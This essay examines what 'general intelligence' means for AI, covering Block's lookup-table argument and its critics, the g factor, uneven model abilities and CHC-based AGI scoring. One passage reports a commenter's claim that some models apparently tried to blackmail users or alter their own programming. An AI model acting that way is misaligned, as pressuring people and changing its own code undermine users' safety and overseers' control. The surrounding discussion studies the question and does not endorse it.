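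Hassabis's theoretical reason is weaker than his historical one. A person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand, but an old laptop with enough storage is also universal in Turing's sense, and that doesn't make it generally intelligent. Running a program is also much easier than discovering the right one from a few examples. Hassabis does assume enough data, but a learner that has seen every answer can reproduce any finite rule without understanding it.

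The invention of chess and aircraft is better evidence, because evolution cannot have directly prepared people for either. Millions of people contributed to modern aircraft over generations, so aircraft show what humanity can do more clearly than what any one person can do. Still, each engineer had to learn subjects that no hunter-gatherer ever studied, which suggests that individual people have a broad, though not unlimited, capacity. That is enough to support the contrast between a general capacity and the human package.

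### A proposal to drop the term

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun et al., February 2026) argues at length that human intelligence is not general. It distinguishes two things people mean when they call it general. One is breadth, because an average educated adult can plan, walk, handle objects and think abstractly, among much else. The other is adaptability, because people can train for medicine, plumbing, mathematics or chess.

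Some argue that neither people's skills nor their adaptability makes them general. An average adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, has adapted to chess about as well as a human can, yet programs that are not particularly hard to write play much better. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards.

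These examples show that human skill has a ceiling, but breadth is about how many things someone can do, not how well. A person who learns chess but always plays badly can still play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better point, that it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then hold up humans as the model of it. People will naturally do well on a list of tasks chosen because people can do them.

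They suggest that researchers aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people cannot do. It would be measured by how fast it learns new skills. They expect such progress to come from specialised systems, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. For example, they think the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. But the energy argument applies only to a system that must learn infinitely many unrelated tasks. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, and the experiments with airline data suggest that many tasks have one.

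Usefully, the proposal does not treat human ability as the limit. However, many people would call a system generally intelligent if it could learn to beat people at everything they do and at other useful things. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the reply that the disagreement is only about words, and answer that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a whole field.

They also don't say what makes a task useful, although the results depend on it. If one system learns protein folding quickly and laundry slowly, and another does the reverse, nobody can rank them without deciding how much each task matters. They reject some rival definitions because researchers cannot assess them, but researchers cannot assess theirs either until someone chooses the tasks. They write of the time a system takes to learn, but it is unclear whether they mean clock time. If they do, the same learner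 becomes more intelligent by their definition when it moves to faster chips. Chollet's measure avoids this result because it counts the information a learner needs.

### What the g factor measures

Psychologists use the phrase "general intelligence" differently. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He suggested that a single factor, which he called g, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research. When researchers combine scores from many tests into the one number that best captures the differences between people, that number typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. Different sets of tests produce almost the same ranking of people, with correlations above 0.95. The number also predicts health and success in education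 and at work.

The pattern is well established, but its cause is uncertain. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single thing in the mind that would explain it. Spearman thought of psychological g as mental energy, and others have identified it with processing speed or a particular brain network. But the pattern could arise without any such thing. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that if each test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will share some of them, so their scores will correlate. A more recent theory is that abilities help one another develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier.

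g describes differences between people, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it. If everyone were an exact copy of one person and got the same scores, psychologists could not calculate g, but each copy could solve as many kinds of problem as the original. The existence of g therefore doesn't show that any particular person's intelligence is general.

Correlations between people may not hold within each person either. Skilled typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, but when any one typist speeds up, accuracy usually falls. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) looked for a similar contrast in mental abilities. They had 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties perform nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about 100 days each, over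 roughly six months. They then checked whether a person who did unusually well on one task on a given day also did unusually well on the others that day. The g factor was much weaker within people than between them, and the pattern of correlations among tasks differed from person to person.

This means that psychologists cannot infer how one person's mind is organised from correlations across people. A common mechanism could still exist, but it would not show up in daily ups and downs if its strength stayed constant in each person for six months.

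Researchers have also calculated a general factor for language models by treating each model like a person taking the tests. This factor is stronger than the human one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that it accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten tests, and Krakauer's analysis found 90% for 19 models on five tests.

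These numbers don't mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Psychologists usually test people of the same era, but developers build each new model to improve on the last, so later models do better than early ones across the board. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known tests. Some of those tests may measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than those for people.

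### Uneven abilities

We also learn little about gaps in each model's abilities from a strong general factor across models. A task that every model fails doesn't distinguish between them, so it has no effect on the factor. Many researchers describe AI as "jagged", meaning a system can be excellent at one problem and fail at another that looks similar or easier.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from a test of simple arithmetic. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The answer is 190, and the size of the five kiwis is irrelevant. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

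In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) found a similar weakness in programming. They asked leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to build a web page for practising three chess positions that are one move from checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they could not do the whole task reliably, most often because they supplied impossible positions. In one position, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program included a chess library that could have caught the mistake. Mineault and colleagues expected newer models to avoid this fault, but thought that other faults would remain hard to predict.

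People, like machines, are much better at some tasks than others. Almost anyone can recognise a friend in a crowd, but few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Human ability would look very uneven if calculators set the standard. So it would be inconsistent to call human intelligence general but not a machine's, merely because the machine is much better in some fields than in others.

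Failures on near-identical problems are more serious. According to The Yale Review, a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but this is much less true of AI. If a model can solve the kiwi problem only when the small kiwis are left out, it probably relied on something narrower than an understanding of arithmetic, such as familiar wording. Irrelevant details can mislead people too, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same altered problems.

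People also seem better at noticing their mistakes and recovering from them. Mineault and colleagues looked for signs of this by examining how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a system were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about 0.3 times as long as those it completes half the time. The early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit this pattern. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, the ratio is about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means that the chance of success falls more gradually as tasks grow beyond the length completed half the time. The newer models therefore do better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict, which contradicts the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that errors in such models grow exponentially. The models still fall short of people by this measure. Meanwhile, the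 length of task that models complete half the time has risen from four minutes to 16 hours.

Mineault and colleagues blame the gaps on training data. People write down their conclusions much more often than the process of checking them, changing their minds and starting again, so models have few examples of that process to learn from. They propose training models on recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud. If they are right, better data would reduce the unevenness. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was less hopeful in autumn 2025, when he said these models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. A year later, the best models could learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the typical successful human player.

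## Whether the capacity to solve problems is enough

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, two agents that would always make the same choices are equally intelligent, even if they work differently inside. Ned Block had already argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that such definitions fail, because a machine could reply to everything as an intelligent person would and have no intelligence. Other critics think that a perfect problem-solver might still lack goals of its own, a grasp of meaning or consciousness, and that intelligence requires one of these.

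### From disposition to capacity

Block, a philosopher of mind, asks whether the Turing test could serve as a definition of intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not what makes one person cleverer than another. A definition that relies on human judges would make a machine's intelligence depend on how gullible the judges are. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

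Block therefore drops the judge and supposes that someone has defined what makes a reply sensible. Intelligence could then be the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A disposition is what a system will in fact do when it receives a certain input. Roughly, it is a list of statements of the form "if the input is i, the output is o".

A highly intelligent person may be paralysed and so have no disposition to reply to anything, or may give stupid replies because they think it safer to look stupid. Block therefore turns from dispositions to capacities, which he describes with statements that also mention the system's inner state: "if the system is in state s and the input is i, the output is o". In people, the relevant states include having working organs of input and output and suitable beliefs and desires. A paralysed mathematician has the capacity to explain a proof, because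 she would explain it if her nerves and muscles worked and she wanted to.

A system doesn't already have a capacity just because some change would give it one. Block points out that surgeons might conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but this doesn't mean that the actual Carter had the capacity to bear children. Similarly, training a text-only model on images gives it a new capacity, whereas a robot that has learned to see only regains the use of an existing one when a technician plugs its loose camera back in.

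The definition is much harder to refute once it refers to a capacity. Philosophers had attacked similar definitions of pain by imagining people who never show the pain they feel, and actors who pretend to be in pain. But someone who hides their intelligence still has the capacity to reply sensibly, and it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence whatever it was asked without being intelligent.

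### A machine that looks up every reply

Block then describes a machine that does just that. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.

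The machine stores all these conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth from one of them. The store is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output.

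Block extends the example to a robot with senses and a moving body. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of possible sequences in an hour is too. If the other senses also have limited resolution, programmers could in principle list every possible course of experience and store a suitable movement for each. Adding sight, touch and movement to the test would therefore not exclude machines that look up stored responses.

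The argument runs:

1. If intelligence were the capacity to respond sensibly to any input, everything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. A lookup machine with that capacity is possible.
3. The lookup machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is something other than that capacity.
5. An intelligent being could have the same capacity as the lookup machine and differ from it in how it produces its responses.
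6. Therefore whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. It rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking everything up, and doesn't require other beings to think as people do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently from ours.

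The argument depends mostly on the third step. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until we learn his method. But Block thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own if engineers equipped it with general ways of learning and solving problems, just as ours is our own although our parents helped to produce it.

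Block argues in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because of its origin. If the same table came about by a cosmic accident, nobody would have thought of the pun first, but the machine would be just as unintelligent. He suggests that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles, but admits that he cannot say much more about it.

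### Whether the conversation gives the machine away

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the example actually supports a form of behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves. With Wittgenstein in mind, he writes that there may be "chaos inside" as far as psychology is concerned.

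Anyone who takes this view has to find a difference between the machine's behaviour and an intelligent speaker's. One possible difference is that the machine couldn't discuss recent news, because the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Block replies that an intelligent castaway like Robinson Crusoe might be unable to discuss it too. Another is that the machine would run out of replies after an hour. Block answers that programmers could write a longer table for any longer test, and that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

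The reply about time is only partly convincing. A person stops because of tiredness or death, while the machine stops because its list has run out. But to explain why this difference matters, we have to say that the person's way of producing replies would also work for new conversations and the machine's would not. That is a fact about how the replies are produced, so it supports Block.

### The size of the table

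Block estimated how many conversations the machine would have to store. He assumed there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. He generously assumed that every region of space 10^−35 metres across could store one bit, which gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits, which Shieber rounded up to 10^200.

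Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table of N bits can cover every conversation only up to about log₂ N bits long. For N = 10^200, the limit is roughly 670 bits. Shieber estimates that English carries about five bits per word, so the limit is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe held 10^1200 bits, the limit would be only about 800 words.

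Shieber calculated how unlikely a machine with an incomplete table is to get lucky with the questions. If the machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning, its chance of handling at least 75 out of 100 randomly chosen ones is less than 1 in 500. With 1,000 lines of questioning, its chance of handling at least 750 is about 1 in 10^27.

His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also considers the time signals need to cross the store, since an answer stored too far away would arrive too late to use in a conversation. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile that held a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

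Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, makes a similar point with arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was replying to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a book. In Levesque's version, a person who cannot add must produce the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers.

Book A simply lists the answers. It is divided into ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on through twenty levels, and the reader finds the right entry by using one of the twenty numbers at each level. Each number has 10^10 possible values, so the book has (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. It would not fit in the universe, even though the question fits on a single page.

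Book B is a pamphlet with a 100-entry table of the sums of two digits and instructions for using it. The reader starts with the right-hand column, uses the table to add its twenty digits one by one, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Levesque says that this person is really adding, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the marks are numbers, but that a reader of Book A would only be simulating addition.

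Looking things up does not disqualify Book A, since Book B also contains a table. Levesque even accepts a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, provided the reader uses it step by step to add longer lists. The reader is then adding with ten billion "digits" instead of ten. In each case, the person breaks the problem into parts and combines the partial results, in a way that would work for other lists with little change. Levesque concludes that any book that could exist and produce the right sums would have to teach its reader to add. He finds it even less plausible that a trick could sustain an unrestricted conversation.

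Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes this contrast in general terms, as one between polynomial and exponential growth. The resources a task needs grow polynomially if they increase with a fixed power of its length. If that power is the square, a task ten times as long needs a hundred times the resources. Resources grow exponentially if each added unit of length multiplies them by a fixed factor. Block's table grows this way, since by Block's figures each new sentence multiplies its size by 10^15.

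The table is still finite, so Aaronson argues that nobody can call it outright impossible for a computer to pass the Turing test. Opponents of AI can either say that passing every test would not be enough for intelligence, or conjecture that no program is much more efficient than the table and that any computer would need astronomical resources to pass. Aaronson saw little hope of proving the conjecture and no compelling evidence for it. It looks less plausible now that language models can hold long conversations on hardware that fits in a building.

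### What is left of the argument

These calculations don't refute Block, because his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is the same thing as the capacity to respond sensibly. If that claim were true, nothing conceivable could have the capacity without the intelligence, just as no conceivable triangle has four sides. Shieber grants that Block is right in principle.

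Shieber's remedy is to count a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had foreseen this kind of proposal and said that accepting it would concede his point, because it places a condition on how the system works inside. He also doubted that the condition picks out the right systems. A cleverly compressed lookup machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, since for all we know their brains only postpone it too.

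So if "in principle" ignores size, Block is still right that intelligence is more than the capacity to give the right responses. But his machine gives us little reason to doubt that a real system with that capacity is intelligent, because no real system could have got it from a complete list. The capacity remains very good evidence of intelligence. Aaronson reports the view that a compact program would need representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason, though he is reluctant to say that compactness could make the difference between having a mind and lacking one. Compactness need not make that difference itself, since it may only be a sign of the right kind of processing.

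Legg and Hutter's definition has a problem, because it gives a lookup table the same score as a person who would respond identically. Under Chollet's measure, their scores differ. The table scores zero because it contains every answer from the start and so has nothing left to generalise.

Block's argument applies to people as well as machines. He observes that a person with an extraordinary memory could recite stored replies in a language they don't understand, and he accepts that a machine with the right processing could be intelligent.

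Michael Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a "Blockhead", a human body controlled by a huge set of spreadsheets instead of a brain, would have beliefs and intelligence. He reasons that our cognitive features are whatever directly causes our intelligent behaviour and our readiness to produce more of it. In people, this is the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, and Blockhead's outputs depend on its inputs in the same way.

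Pelczar answers the complaint that someone wrote all of Blockhead's responses in advance with a story about a demon. Before your birth, the demon writes down every response your brain could ever give. It then follows its notes to move your brain from each state to the next. Pelczar thinks you would still have all your beliefs and desires. Perhaps you would, but your brain would still pass through its usual inner states, with only their cause changed, and Blockhead has no such states.

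Pelczar also argues that evolution selected brains mainly for the behaviour they produce, so intelligence must consist in how their outputs depend on their inputs. But a trait can be different from the effect it was selected for, as fur is different from keeping warm. Pelczar admits that the evolutionary argument leaves room for disagreement. Still, Block doesn't say what the richness that his machine lacks is, so he has little to offer someone who doesn't share his reaction to the machine.

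### From the table to language models

In the comments at Daily Nous in 2026, Tim Maudlin used the lookup table to argue that the definition Chen and colleagues start from "fails immediately". A large enough table could handle any task that involves a keyboard, he wrote, but nobody would call it intelligent. He doesn't think its impossible size matters. Once we know that an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, he says, how large it has to be is an open question, and language models prove that it can be smaller than the visible universe.

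His remark about language models assumes what it needs to prove. The table shows that some conceivable systems with the right outputs lack intelligence, but language models do not look up complete replies in a list. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 16 trillion bits if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. By Shieber's formula, a table of that size could cover every conversation only up to about nine words. AI systems have also proved conjectures that nobody had proved before, so those proofs could not have been stored in advance. This rules out a simple table, but it doesn't establish that the processing is rich enough to meet Block's standard for intelligence. He suspected that a few small tables and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test.

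Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. He says we first understand intelligence from our own case and attribute it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something similar. Knowing that an answer came from an unaided human brain is part of that reason. He compares this to recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if we know that many people have spent a long time making imitations. He would take good answers as stronger evidence of intelligence if they came from a silicon alien than from an AI, because the alien would presumably have evolved much as we did.

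This is sensible advice about how much evidence to ask for. But just as a suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open, researchers can give a model problems unlike any in its training or study what happens inside it. Chen and colleagues also call their definition a starting point and base their argument on accumulating evidence, so a counterexample to the definition does not refute the argument.

### An oracle without goals

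Chen and colleagues accept that the language models of early 2026, unlike people, did not form independent goals or act unprompted. Even coding agents, they wrote, typically act only when a user starts a task. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. They consider such an oracle intelligent, and think autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

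Will Conner complained that they give almost no argument for this. He suggested that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals. The oracle example will not persuade anyone who already thinks that intelligence requires goals, because they can simply deny that the oracle is generally intelligent.

Block's distinction between capacity and disposition gives Chen and colleagues a better reply. A severely apathetic patient may start nothing for weeks and still solve a puzzle when a doctor asks. We would say that the patient was intelligent the whole time. Motivation, like a working voice, is one of the conditions for using a capacity. The oracle likewise may have the capacity to solve any problem, even though it has no disposition to start anything.

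Some goals are part of problem-solving, however. Someone planning an expedition has to see that they need a boat, that a boat costs money, and that the plan must change if the money runs out. A system that could not form such intermediate goals would fail at many problems, so Conner is right to this extent. But an oracle that answered every question accurately could also answer questions about what to aim for next. A simple program could ask it for the next goal after every step and carry out the answer, and the combined system would adapt its goals to new situations.

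The oracle would still lack final goals, the things a being wants for their own sake. These seem to have little to do with ability, since two equally intelligent people can want opposite things. People also don't invent their most basic goals, since nobody decides to feel hunger or curiosity. If goals from evolution can be a person's own, it is not obvious why goals from training could never be a machine's own.

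Another commenter at Daily Nous, Andrew, asked whether some models already have goals, since they had apparently tried to blackmail users or change their own programming. Someone replied that chatbots in such cases were imitating their training data. That explanation is less natural for an agent that can send messages and alter files, because its outputs are actions. It can still be hard to tell whether an action comes from a lasting goal or from how someone set up the task.

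### Grasping what words mean

Edward Feser's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) objects to Chen and colleagues' definition on three grounds. Feser says the definition is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence. He also considers it too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellowish metal, which a miner could not use to tell gold from pyrite. Finally, he argues that it confuses intelligence with its results. According to Feser, intelligence is the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another, and people can do mathematics and science because they have these abilities.

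Feser's definition doesn't mention speed, senses or a body. It doesn't obviously exclude machines either, since a system that proves a new theorem appears to reason from one proposition to another. Feser says this is only an appearance, because a computer responds to the physical form of symbols, which he calls syntax, and not to their meaning, or semantics. The printed word "love" usually expresses the concept of love, so a program that tracks the word can produce text much like what someone who has the concept would write. In his view, better data and algorithms only make the simulation more convincing. He compares programmers to stage magicians such as Penn and Teller. We know they aren't doing real magic, however good their tricks become, because their methods are the wrong kind.

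The comparison works because real magic, by definition, does not use ordinary physical methods, but Feser and his opponents disagree about whether intelligence can use them. Nerve cells respond to chemical and electrical signals, not to meanings, so the same reasoning would show that brains do not understand anything, unless people have something more. A commenter on Feser's post adds that children learn language from sounds and other people's behaviour, which are all physical, so Feser needs to explain how children get from these to meaning.

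The commenter also questions how Feser separates intelligence from its results. Brain damage can leave someone unable to do mathematics, and Feser takes this as a sign that mathematical ability is a result of intelligence rather than part of it. But brain damage can also block logical reasoning, which he counts as part of intelligence itself.

On Feser's view, no future achievement by a computer could show that it understands. This alone does not make him wrong, because he, like Block, is making a claim about what intelligence is. But Block could point to a particular fault, that the machine only searches a list, while Feser's objection applies to every algorithm, including one that takes problems apart as Levesque's pamphlet does. If Feser is right, people and computers differ in principle, but the difference has nothing to do with pace or expression. A computer that spoke slowly, gestured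 and smiled would understand no more than one that printed text.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Pelczar treats whether a machine is intelligent and whether it is conscious as separate questions. He counts intelligence as a cognitive property, along with having beliefs and desires. Phenomenal properties are those that make a state, such as pain, feel like something to whoever is in it. He illustrates the difference with the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. The zombie would solve the same puzzles as the person. Pelczar says that if zombies are possible, some are clearly more intelligent than others.

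Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are possible, but ordinary cases also suggest that intelligence and consciousness are different. A newborn baby in pain is conscious but can solve hardly any problems. An adult who gives up on a crossword clue at night may think of the answer in the morning, with no awareness of having worked it out. These cases show that being more conscious of a problem and being better at solving it need not go together. They do not prove that something wholly unconscious could have general intelligence, because the baby and the adult are both conscious beings.

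Block's statements fit this separation between intelligence and sentience. In 1981 he accepted that a machine with the right mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would be intelligent. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Block replied on Twitter that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly through electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant. His reply is about sentience, although Pelczar reads it as denying that such a machine has any kind of mind. Someone can consistently hold that feeling depends on what a system is made of and that intelligence depends on how it processes information.

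General intelligence might still need consciousness to solve problems. But AI systems can write software and prove theorems, so either those tasks don't require consciousness or the systems have it, as people do. One could avoid both conclusions by defining intelligence to include experience, but then nobody could say whether a system that had just proved a famous conjecture was intelligent until they had found out whether it felt anything.

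## Tests that take human abilities as the standard

Block could say only that his lookup machine lacked a certain richness in its processing. Psychologists who test people have had to be more specific, because they have to write test questions. Over more than a century they have compiled lists of the mental abilities in which people differ, and some AI researchers now use such a list to assess machines. On this approach, a machine has general intelligence if it can match a well-educated person in every ability on the list. The lists usually include speed, sight and hearing, so the approach seems to make these human traits part of intelligence.

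### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The usual starting point is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. All three relied on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For instance, people with large vocabularies tend to know many facts, and people who are good at picturing a rotated shape tend to be good at picturing a folded one. If scores correlate more strongly within each pair than across the pairs, the analysis yields two factors. Psychologists then name each factor after what its tests seem to have in common, which here would be acquired knowledge and visual processing.

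Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill gained by learning. Horn added more abilities. In 1993 Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of words. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and processing speed, and the top layer is the g factor.

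The theory is less unified than its name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the joint name dates from 1999, when the developers of two intelligence tests wanted a convenient label. Neither Horn nor Carroll had agreed to a merger. Horn thought that g was only a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something real in the brain. McGrew therefore recommends calling CHC a family of theories. Critics have also called the evidence circular, because test developers used the theory to design tests and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew accepts that this was a problem in the early years, but points to a later analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

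The number of broad abilities is still unsettled. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, a recent version has 17, three of them unconfirmed, including the processing of touch. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) keep only fluid and crystallised intelligence, because two quantities are easier to model than 17. Their model therefore leaves out speed and the senses.

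An ability is on the list because people differ in it and someone has devised tests that measure the difference. This is a good reason to include it in a description of human minds, but it doesn't show that the ability is part of intelligence. Nearly everyone who takes these tests can see, hear and move, and thinks at roughly a human pace. Factor analysis of their scores can show that quick people also tend to reason well, but it can't show whether a slow nonhuman reasoner would be less intelligent.

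McGrew reports that Cattell thought a few general capacities, including fluid reasoning, memory and speed, play a part in almost every mental task and reflect limits on the brain as a whole. By contrast, he called sight, hearing, smell, taste, touch and the control of movement "provincial powers". On this view, speed is more central to human intelligence than the senses are.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

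*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) turns the theory into a scoring system for AI. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The system covers ten abilities based on CHC, each worth ten points, and uses tasks adapted from tests for people. A score of 100% means AGI. The paper applies the system to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

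| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
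| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These figures are from 2025. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded by comparing the model's results with many proposed tests for AGI. It found that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed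 dimensions. So the 57% can't serve as an estimate of what AI can do now.

Hendrycks and colleagues give much less weight to new problems than Chollet does. They place ARC-style puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, so a perfect result could add at most ten points out of 100. Walsh, an expert quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, similarly describes ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, not of human intelligence as a whole.

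Speed and the senses also affect scores outside their own rows. Eight of the ten points for working memory are for tasks with sounds, pictures or both. Some of the points for retrieving memories reward people and models for producing ideas or names quickly, and the hearing tests require a model with a voice to keep up a conversation without long delays. The speed row consists of ten one-point tests. Both models earned points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for the other seven, such as reacting to a signal or using a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 handles images slowly and often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. Faster chips could therefore raise a model's score even if the model learned nothing new.

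The researchers left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't explain why they kept sight and hearing. They could justify a test of picking out a rotated shape because it measures what a mind does with an image, not how sharp the eyes are. The same reasoning would justify including touch, since recognising a key in a coat pocket by feel takes more than sensitive fingertips. The mouse test is even harder to reconcile with their aim, since it rewards moving a pointer quickly and accurately.

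### How far the total depends on the list

Readers can use the published rows to recalculate the scores for other lists. The last line of this table adds touch and movement, at ten points each, and assumes both models would have scored zero on them.

| Abilities counted | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 27 of 100 (27%) | 57 of 100 (57%) |
| Without speed | 24 of 90 (27%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
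| Without vision and hearing | 27 of 80 (34%) | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Without vision, hearing and speed | 24 of 70 (34%) | 44 of 70 (63%) |
| Also without working-memory tasks that use pictures or sound | 24 of 62 (39%) | 42 of 62 (68%) |
| All ten, plus touch and movement | 27 of 120 (23%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |

The same GPT-5 results amount to less than half of human ability on one list and more than two thirds on another. On every list, though, GPT-5 scores far higher than GPT-4 and well below 100%. Of the 43 points it missed on the original list, only 17 were for vision, hearing and speed. It lost more through failing to store new memories, inventing facts when recalling old ones, and having a weak working memory. So even someone who thinks the senses and speed have nothing to do with intelligence had good reason in 2025 to say that GPT-5 lacked something educated adults have.

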